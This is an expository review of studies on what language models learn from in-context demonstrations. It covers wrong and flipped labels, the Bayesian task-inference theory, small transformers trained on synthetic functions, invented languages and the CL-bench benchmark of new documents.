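In their set-up, the slope β₁ averaged 0.309. Random labels on a two-class task are about half right, so this slope implies that they lower accuracy by about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest value on a dataset of posts that may contain hate speech. On that dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was 80 points lower with all labels wrong than with all labels right. If most of the posts were harmless, most of the wrong labels would have been "hate", and the model could have repeated the most common label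 without learning a reversed rule.

Yoo and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score without demonstrations)

If the three scores are 80, 70 and 50, the ratio is 10/30, so a third of the benefit depends on correct labels. Like the slope, this ratio varied widely between datasets. Correct labels mattered least on tasks where the model barely beat chance, which supports the suspicion that Min and colleagues' average included many tasks the models could not do. The channel method also made models less sensitive to wrong labels, so part of the disagreement comes from how each team obtained and scored its answers.

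### Task recognition and task learning

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named two possible effects of demonstrations. Task recognition is identifying a known task from its inputs and labels, without using how they are paired, while task learning is picking up a new mapping from the pairs. They measured recognition by using random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and giving no instruction. Even "0" tends to suggest something negative, so they reassigned the symbols to classes for each prompt.

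The experiments used GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets. Scores with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance. Scores with abstract labels rose with model size and the number of demonstrations, but only larger models benefited much from extra demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary ones. Scores with abstract labels improved less on natural language inference than on sentiment classification, which is an easier task.

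This largely reconciles the earlier results. Min and colleagues mostly tested models with 13 billion weights or fewer and used 16 demonstrations. Under those conditions, models relied mainly on recognising the task.

Flipped labels are a harder test than symbols because the model has to act against the meanings of the words. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by researchers at Google, tested them with 16 demonstrations per class. As more labels were flipped, text-davinci-002's average accuracy against the original labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its answers would have given 9.7%, so the model followed the flipped rule most of the time. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. The researchers concluded that the ability to override word meanings emerges in large models.

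Instruction tuning had mixed effects. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. But with "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the untuned model by 9.6 points. Tuning seems to have made the model rely more on both the example pairs and the ordinary meanings of words. It does not always stop a model from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 did so and was also instruction-tuned.

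### Private messages and stubborn preferences

Wrong labels can make a model much less confident without changing its answer, so accuracy alone may not show their effect. Kossen and colleagues also measured the log-probability of the correct answer, using as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. Random labels lowered this log-probability for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on all nine tasks. On film reviews it fell by 0.51 on average, about the same as a drop in confidence from 95% to 57%, at which the model would still choose the right label.

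They also built a task that could not have been in any training data. Two of the researchers collected private messages they had sent each other, and the models had to identify who wrote each one. All the models except one small Falcon model did better than chance, and the larger Llama 2 models did better than the smaller ones. This is much stronger evidence of task learning than a good score on film reviews, because pretraining could not have taught the models how these two people write to each other. But the new rule still belongs to a familiar kind of task. The models had probably read plenty about telling writers apart, and may have picked up on simple cues such as punctuation or favourite subjects.

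With flipped labels, large models learned to give the reversed answers more often than chance. But they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the models about the flip helped with short prompts but not with longer ones. When the labels were "A" and "B", models learned either assignment equally easily. They learned these labels more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than flipped ones, as one would expect if the ordinary meanings interfered.

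Kossen and colleagues also switched between ordinary and flipped labels partway through the prompt. Even after equal numbers of demonstrations of each kind, the models' predictions tended to follow the more recent rule. An ideal learner would have weighed all the demonstrations equally.

### Label set, format and F1

In NER, demonstrations show the model which entity types to use and how to write its answer, as well as how to recognise names. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, tried to measure these contributions separately. They gave four instruction-tuned models, including ChatGPT and the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, five demonstrations per task. On nine classification datasets, they divided the improvement over zero-shot prompting into three parts:

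- **Label set:** correct answers gained because the model stopped using labels outside the permitted set, such as "neutral" when the choices were "positive" and "negative".
- **Format:** correct answers gained because the scoring script could now read them.
- **Discrimination:** correct answers gained where the model had already given a readable, permitted label but the wrong one.

Each part is net of the correct answers lost through the opposite change. Label set and format helped every model on every dataset. Discrimination contributed least, and on each dataset it was negative for at least one model. Listing the permitted labels in the instruction generally worked about as well as giving demonstrations, and adding demonstrations to that instruction helped very little.

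Wrong labels in the demonstrations reduced discrimination but left the other two parts almost unchanged. This could explain Min and colleagues' result, since even a wrongly labelled demonstration shows the permitted labels and the format. The method may underestimate learning, though. If an answer changes from unreadable to correct, the method attributes the whole improvement to format, even if the model would have given the wrong label before.

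Long and colleagues also tested models on CoNLL-2003 and WNUT 2017. A model often marks different names with and without demonstrations, so they could not compare the two prompts answer by answer and instead counted how many errors of each kind disappeared. Format contributed little, probably because the instruction already asked for names and their types. The instruction did not list the permitted types, so seeing the label set in the demonstrations could help more, especially with WNUT types such as "creative-work" that a model is unlikely to guess. Discrimination was high for GPT-3 but low or negative for ChatGPT. These counts do not show how many points of F1 each part contributed.

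A small example shows how much F1 can rise when a model gets no better at recognising names. Suppose a test contains ten names, and the model classifies eight correctly and two incorrectly, with or without demonstrations. Without them, it describes two of the eight in a sentence that the script cannot parse, and labels two others "company" and "country" where the test requires "organisation" and "location". It also marks three dates, which the test does not count as names. The rows below correct these problems one after another.

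| Output | Correct | Wrong | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without demonstrations | 4 | 7 | 6 | 0.38 |
| All names in a readable format | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0.52 |
| "Company" and "country" renamed | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Dates left out | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |

Format alone raises F1 by 0.14, and using the right label set adds another 0.28, but the model still misclassifies the same two names. A fairer zero-shot baseline would specify the entity types, what to leave out and the output format. Any further gain from demonstrations would be better evidence of learning, though it could still come from the annotators' conventions. It would also be useful to test prompted models with the type names replaced by letters, which Zhan and colleagues apparently tried only on fine-tuned models.

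In summarisation, the counterpart of format is style. Long and colleagues rewrote the summaries in the demonstrations without changing their meaning. On the SAMSum chats, ordinary demonstrations raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L from 26.4 to 32.3, but demonstrations with more formal summaries raised it only to 27.6, so about four-fifths of the gain disappeared. With the ordinary demonstrations, the model had apparently copied the references' style, which ROUGE rewards.

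### Results on newer models

Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reproduced the finding that random labels do little harm, using models of up to 8 billion weights. But when all eight demonstrations had the same label, accuracy on inputs from the other class fell to 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and the correct ordinary word less than 0.2%. This supports Min and colleagues' view that demonstrations show a model which answers are possible. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit advertising, also gives some support to their finding about format, because a Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with none.

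The broader conclusion that correct labels barely matter no longer holds. *Learn to Select* (2025) reports that changing the labels can substantially affect Qwen2.5 7B. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when written definitions conflict with demonstrations, using three collections of political texts. They moved each definition to a different label and scored the models on the new pairings. When the demonstrations kept the old labels, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's F1 was about 0.02. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 when they relabelled the demonstrations to match the definitions. Llama 3.3 70B's F1 also rose.

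The demonstrations clearly had more influence than the definitions, but the model may not have learned the categories from them. Mishra and colleagues retrieved the examples most similar to each text. On two of the three collections, a simple vote among those examples' labels gave 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral got from demonstrations with the original labels.

Evidence on flipped labels in small models is mixed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that the models cannot override word meanings. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are more useful: with eight demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored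 92.5% on film reviews with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones. The flipped labels cancelled the model's usual preference but did not establish the opposite rule. The Google study used four times as many demonstrations for two-class tasks, so eight may have been too few.

Other studies did find that small models can learn flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models, including some with fewer than 1.5 billion weights, learned them on tasks about understanding a given text. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports the same behaviour, to varying degrees, in a family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The 2023 conclusion that only very large models can override word meanings therefore looks wrong, although none of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

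Kossen and colleagues' finding that models' prior preferences persist has held up better. Bornschein and colleagues swapped "yes" and "no" in a task of judging whether a series of steps returns to the starting point. Prompting alone did badly, while fine-tuning did much better. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on detecting toxic posts. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt refinement corrected only 34.8% of the models' zero-shot errors, and the errors models were most confident about were the hardest to correct. Some of the errors may not have been real, since people disagree about what counts as toxic.

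Success with renamed labels is also weaker evidence of learning than it first seemed. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, propose that a model first solves the task in its usual way and then translates the answer into the labels used in the demonstrations. The first step would be the same whether the labels were "true" and "false" or "cat" and "dog". They found evidence for both steps in models with up to 70 billion weights.

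Gao and Gao traced a similar process in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text, store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. Later heads match the new sentence to a stored class and copy the label at that position. In one test, they replaced a demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class but kept the label. This reduced the odds of the right label over the other by a factor of about 18. Replacing the sentence with a different one of the same class changed the odds by only about 8%.

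The models had therefore learned from the prompt which label went with which class, but they could already tell the classes apart. Pan and colleagues had noted in 2023 that learning abstract labels might be an advanced form of task recognition. Testing whether a task is learned or recognised requires classes the model could not already tell apart, as with the private messages, so renaming the labels of a familiar task is not enough.

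## Tasks built to be absent from the training data

Besides using private messages, researchers have built tasks from scratch. Some train small models on a known set of tasks, so they can say exactly which other tasks are new to the models. Others test existing large models on invented material, such as the laws of a fictional country.

### Choosing among known tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a model infers which of its pretraining tasks is likely to have produced the prompt. On this account, pretraining teaches the model to do this because a document usually keeps to one subject, and inferring the subject helps to predict the next word. The researchers trained small networks on artificial text with this property, and the networks learned in context.

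Suppose the right task starts with a probability of 0.001, and each demonstration is five times likelier under that task than under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, the odds in its favour after n demonstrations are

(0.001 / 0.999) × 5ⁿ

The table converts the odds into probabilities and adds two other starting points.

| Demonstrations | Start at 0.001 | Start at 0.000001 | Start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
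| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.06% | 0 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 28% | 0 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 66% | 0 |

If the right task has a prior of 0.001, it becomes the most probable task after five demonstrations. If its prior is a thousand times smaller, it needs only four more. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later version of the theory in which the error likewise grows only with the logarithm of the number of components the model chooses from. But if the prior is zero, it stays at zero whatever the demonstrations show, and the model settles on whichever known task fits them best.

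The factor of five also depends on the demonstrations. Tong and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris. Both pairs fit "capital" and "largest city", so they don't distinguish the two rules. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would rule out "capital". In a similar test, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights had to name the sport associated with a country. It was right 60% of the time after eight demonstrations that pointed to one rule, and 20% of the time after eight that fitted several.

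This theory describes task recognition. Researchers can most easily test whether a model can do more than that when they control all of its training data.

### A small model that solves new tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on numbers instead of text. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise. The model had to predict the sum for eight new numbers. Training used a fixed set of weight lists, so every other list had zero probability under the training distribution.

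The researchers compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One, a memoriser, considers only the lists of weights from training and averages their predictions according to how well each list fits the examples. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that can fit any weights.

Suppose the task has a single weight and training contained only the rules y = 2x and y = 5x. The prompt gives two examples of y = 3x, (1, 3) and (2, 6), so the right answer for an input of 4 is 12. At the study's noise level, the memoriser relies almost entirely on y = 2x, the nearer of the two rules, and answers 8. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 15/5.25, or 2.86, and answers 11.4. More examples would bring ridge regression closer to 12, but would only make the memoriser rely more on y = 2x.

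With up to about 64 weight lists in training, the transformer behaved like the memoriser, doing very well on those lists and badly on new ones. As the number of lists grew, it moved towards ridge regression, crossing a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. More training on the same lists made it more like the memoriser below that threshold, but more like ridge regression and better at new tasks above it.

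The transformer had therefore solved tasks with a prior of zero, which the Bayesian theory rules out when applied to the actual training tasks. The new tasks were still very similar to the old ones because the weights for both came from the same bell-shaped distribution, so the rule was new but belonged to a familiar family.

The distribution of the training tasks may matter more than their number. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied the same problem with kernel regression, a simpler method whose learning they could predict mathematically. In their example with only 16 training tasks, the error on new tasks first fell close to that of the general solution, then rose again as the method memorised the 16. In transformers, they substantially delayed memorisation without adding tasks, by making the training tasks follow a bell-shaped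 distribution more closely.

### Small models that fail on new families

The same kind of model can fail when a new task combines two families of functions that it learned separately. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on straight lines and sine waves. Given examples from either family, it identified the family and predicted new points well. Its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a blend of the two, unless one dominated enough that a line or a wave alone was a good approximation.

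Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested how much training on combinations a model needs. One model trained on five kinds of wave, such as sin x and cos 2x, each multiplied by a random number. Another trained on four of these and on weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x, with the same amount of data overall. These are the squared errors on sums that neither model had trained on, with 30 to 39 examples in the prompt:

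| Test function | Trained on single waves | Trained on one kind of sum as well |
|---|---|---|
| sin x with cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 |
| cos x with sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| sin x with cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |
| All four waves | 0.184 | 0.0007 |

A model trained on one kind of sum could handle most of the others, but a model trained on single waves usually could not. The exception was the sum of sin x and cos x, which was easy for both models. For products of waves, training on some kinds of product helped less with the others, but the benefit grew as training included more kinds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that transformers generalise within a type of problem but not between types.

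*To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?* (Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on arithmetic tasks of the form z = ax + by. The model could solve tasks it had partly learned. It did not extrapolate to unseen tasks, although its internal representations distinguished them from familiar ones. More varied training tasks improved its in-context learning, which agrees with Raventós and colleagues. The two studies probably reached different answers about unseen tasks because they differed in how many tasks the model trained on and how much the new tasks differed from those.

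Generalisation also depends on the range of numbers used in training. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, found that all their small models had "boundary values" beyond which they stopped generalising. Training on a wider range moved the boundaries outwards but made the models less precise. The earlier *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reported more encouraging results. When the researchers changed the prompts given to a model trained on linear functions, for example by adding noise, its error rose only gradually and stayed close to that of a standard statistical method. However, such changes alter the examples more than the type of rule.

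### Building a new task from known steps

In October 2026, Tong and colleagues applied the Bayesian theory to the workaround for a zero prior mentioned earlier, which is to break an unfamiliar task into familiar steps. Demonstrations can help the model identify each step, but the errors add up. If each of ten steps goes wrong 2% of the time, the plan can fail up to 20% of the time. A single unfamiliar step can also spoil the result.

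Their experiment tested seven-digit addition with the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. One plan used only operations that the researchers had trained the model to do. To add 4,381,527 and 2,516,349, the model can add the first six digits of each (438,152 + 251,634 = 689,786), multiply by 10, add the last digits (7 + 9 = 16) and combine the results to get 6,897,876. Another plan included seven-digit additions as steps, which the model could not do reliably. This plan worked worse than asking for the answer directly.

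The researchers supplied the plan. The theory does not explain how a model would find one, and finding a plan is a large part of the difficulty with an unfamiliar task. The theory does suggest why a model that reasons in writing before it answers could solve tasks that a model cannot solve if it has to predict the answer immediately.

### From small models to large ones

A transformer trained only on pairs of numbers has nothing else to draw on. A large language model is trained on text covering an enormous range of tasks. Nobody can list them all, so nobody can show that the model's prior for a given task is zero. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks, but they think their moderate threshold may mean that language models can solve many tasks quite unlike their training text.

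Some evidence suggests that large-scale pretraining does not remove the limits seen in small models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to fit functions, and the model also learned new combinations of functions from examples only if its fine-tuning had included some combinations. But the fine-tuning may have narrowed how the model used prompts, so the result does not show what Llama 3 could learn without it.

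Their test of tool use is more realistic, but its results are less clear-cut. They fine-tuned one copy of a Llama 2 model on requests that needed one software tool, and another copy on requests that needed several. On new requests that needed several tools, 16 demonstrations raised the first model's accuracy from 24.1% to 26.3% and the second's from 29.0% to 32.0%. The first model improved less, but its improvement suggests that transfer between types of problem did not fail completely.

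Azizian and Hasan (2026) report in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that including more extreme tasks in training helps a model identify an unusual task from its prompt, but makes it generalise worse when training data is limited.

Large models can do some function tasks without special training. *Yi* (2024), a report on a Chinese language model of the same name, describes a test in which models had to infer the hidden weights in a sum from examples. Yi, with 34 billion parameters, and Llama 2, with 70 billion, did best when the weights were 1 and −1. With five weights, only the largest models often got the exact answer. But weights of 1 and −1 are ordinary subtraction, and the five weights were all 1, which is ordinary addition, so the models only had to recognise an operation they already knew. The results therefore don't show the success that Shinto and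 colleagues did not find. Weights such as 3 and −7 would have been a better test.

The small models are therefore most useful for showing what is possible and what it depends on. If one of them fails, that is weak evidence that a much larger model with broader training and room to reason would also fail.

### Invented languages and a grammar book

A made-up formal language gives a large model a rule it cannot have seen. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, wrote grammars that generate strings of symbols, usually digits. In one, a 9 is always followed by 8 and then 7. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, example strings and no instructions. The score is the chance that a model gives a valid string a higher probability than a string with a single error, so guessing gives 0.5.

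With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. The models had learned something new from their prompts, since they could not have learned from training data which strings were valid. However, they may not have learned the full grammar, because a model can detect many of the errors from pairs of neighbouring digits that never occurred together in the examples.

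Fine-tuning on the same strings generally worked better, and with enough of them every model scored above 0.99. But when the researchers changed the grammar after training, both methods performed about equally, and did well only on the language closest to the original.

Prompted models were also sensitive to the symbols used. A Qwen model tested on three alphabets had its worst in-context results when the digits were replaced with tokens that had barely occurred in pretraining, even though the grammar was unchanged. Learning a new rule from a prompt evidently depends on how well the model has already learned the symbols, which would matter for NER on rare chemical names.

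In the 2025 paper *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter argues that in-context learning mathematically counts as learning. But in a large set of tests designed to account for memorisation, changes in the data and the wording of prompts, he found that models had limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. Their accuracy varied between formally similar tasks, which suggests that they relied more on regularities in the prompt than on the underlying rule.

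Natural languages can also be nearly absent from training data. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced MTOB, a test of translation to and from Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers. Each model gets a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. Translations are scored from 0 to 100 by how much their character sequences overlap with those of a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, compared with 51.6 and 57.0 for a person who had learned from the same materials.

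In 2024, Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. They found no evidence that the models made effective use of the grammatical explanations, so the earlier scores are weak evidence that a model can learn a language from its description. An ordinary translation model, fine-tuned on the translated sentences, did about as well as a language model given the whole book. Although the language was new, the models translated it in a familiar way, mostly by matching words and phrases across pairs of sentences. Both studies used models that are now old, so current ones may make better use of a grammar.

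### CL-bench: learning from new documents

CL-bench is the largest of these tests for large models. Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University published it in February 2026. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 "contexts", which are documents or data containing the knowledge the tasks require. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented material, altered real material or used very specialised or recent sources. Together, a context and its task average about 10,400 tokens and can reach 65,000.

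| Type of context | Example | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Judging a case under a fictional country's laws | 663 | 25% | 18% |
| Systems of rules | Writing code in an invented programming language | 566 | 24% | 17% |
| Procedures | Finding a fault with the help of a new product's manual | 471 | 24% | 19% |
| Data and simulations | Working out a law from experimental data | 199 | 18% | 12% |

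The experts also wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements. GPT-5.1 marked the answers, and a model was counted as solving a task only if its answer met every requirement. When people checked 100 of these judgments, they agreed with more than 90%.

In one task, a user demands an urgent delivery of hazardous material by drone and names a function that would skip the safety checks. The manual in the context contains no such function and requires airspace to be requested before launch. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative left out the airspace request and details such as the drone's number. The response met two of the four requirements, so it scored zero.

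The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The last two columns show results from Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), who reran the test in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*.

| Model | Dou and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | With a list of requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 28.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | – | – |
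| o3 | 17.8 | – | – |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6 | – | – |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 16.1 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5 27B | – | 14.1 | 19.4 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | – | – |

These percentages look very low, partly because a task counts as solved only if the model meets every requirement. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 17 in a typical task only 24% of the time. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the requirements. It missed just one requirement in another 281 tasks, and counting those as solved would raise its score from 22.6% to about 37%. Dou and colleagues did not test any people, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

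Zhong and colleagues sorted the requirements into those about the content of an answer and those about its form or procedure, such as a prescribed label or an order of steps. When GPT-5.1 missed only one requirement, that requirement concerned form or procedure three times out of four. None of twelve methods for finding or checking information, such as searching the context for relevant passages, raised its score by a full point.

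A simpler change helped more. Before answering, the model used the context to list every requirement for a valid answer. It then wrote a draft, checked it against the list and corrected it. The lists covered 94% of the rubric's requirements on form and procedure, although the model had no access to the task's rubric. GPT-5.1 could therefore find most of these requirements, but did not reliably apply them when it answered directly.

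All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so their scores don't show current limits. Newer models don't always do better, though. GPT-5.2 solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.1, often because it broke rules stated in the context or lost track of a long chain of reasoning.

### The same tasks without the context

Dou and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 a random sample of 1,000 tasks with the contexts removed, and it solved 0.9% of them. With the contexts, it solved 23.7% of the full set.

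This comparison is strong evidence because it does not require access to the training data. The model and the scoring were the same in both conditions, so if GPT-5.1 had memorised the answers, it could have given them without the context. The result also shows that the automatic marker rarely accepts a clearly wrong answer, although it may be less reliable on answers that are nearly right. The GPT-3 test with made-up words had no comparable control, and searches for leaked examples can always miss some.

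The control shows that the model needed the context, but not which part of it. Removing a context takes away the new knowledge along with the required format, labels and procedures. Zhong and colleagues classified 55% of the rubric's requirements as form or procedure, and a model could infer only 23% of these from the user's question. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that already knew the subject perfectly would still fail most tasks without the context. The score of 0.9% therefore does not prove that all the knowledge was new. Some of the specialised material may have been in GPT-5.1's training data, and the context may have helped the model recall it.

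New knowledge is also different from a new skill. Dou and colleagues say that the model takes only the knowledge from the context and brings its own ability to reason. Judging a case under invented laws requires new facts, but lawyers often apply unfamiliar statutes, and the web has many examples of their reasoning. The tasks closest to learning a rule from demonstrations require the model to work out a general law from data. GPT-5.1 solved 31% of the tasks based on experimental data, but only 17% of those based on observational records. Dou and colleagues ran the control on one model and did not report results for these groups separately.

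A stricter control would leave the format and procedures in the context and change only the knowledge. In the drone task, the researchers could write two versions of the manual with the same layout, one placing the airspace request after loading and the other before it. A model that used the manual would change the order of its steps to match, while one that relied on training data about other drones would give the same order both times.
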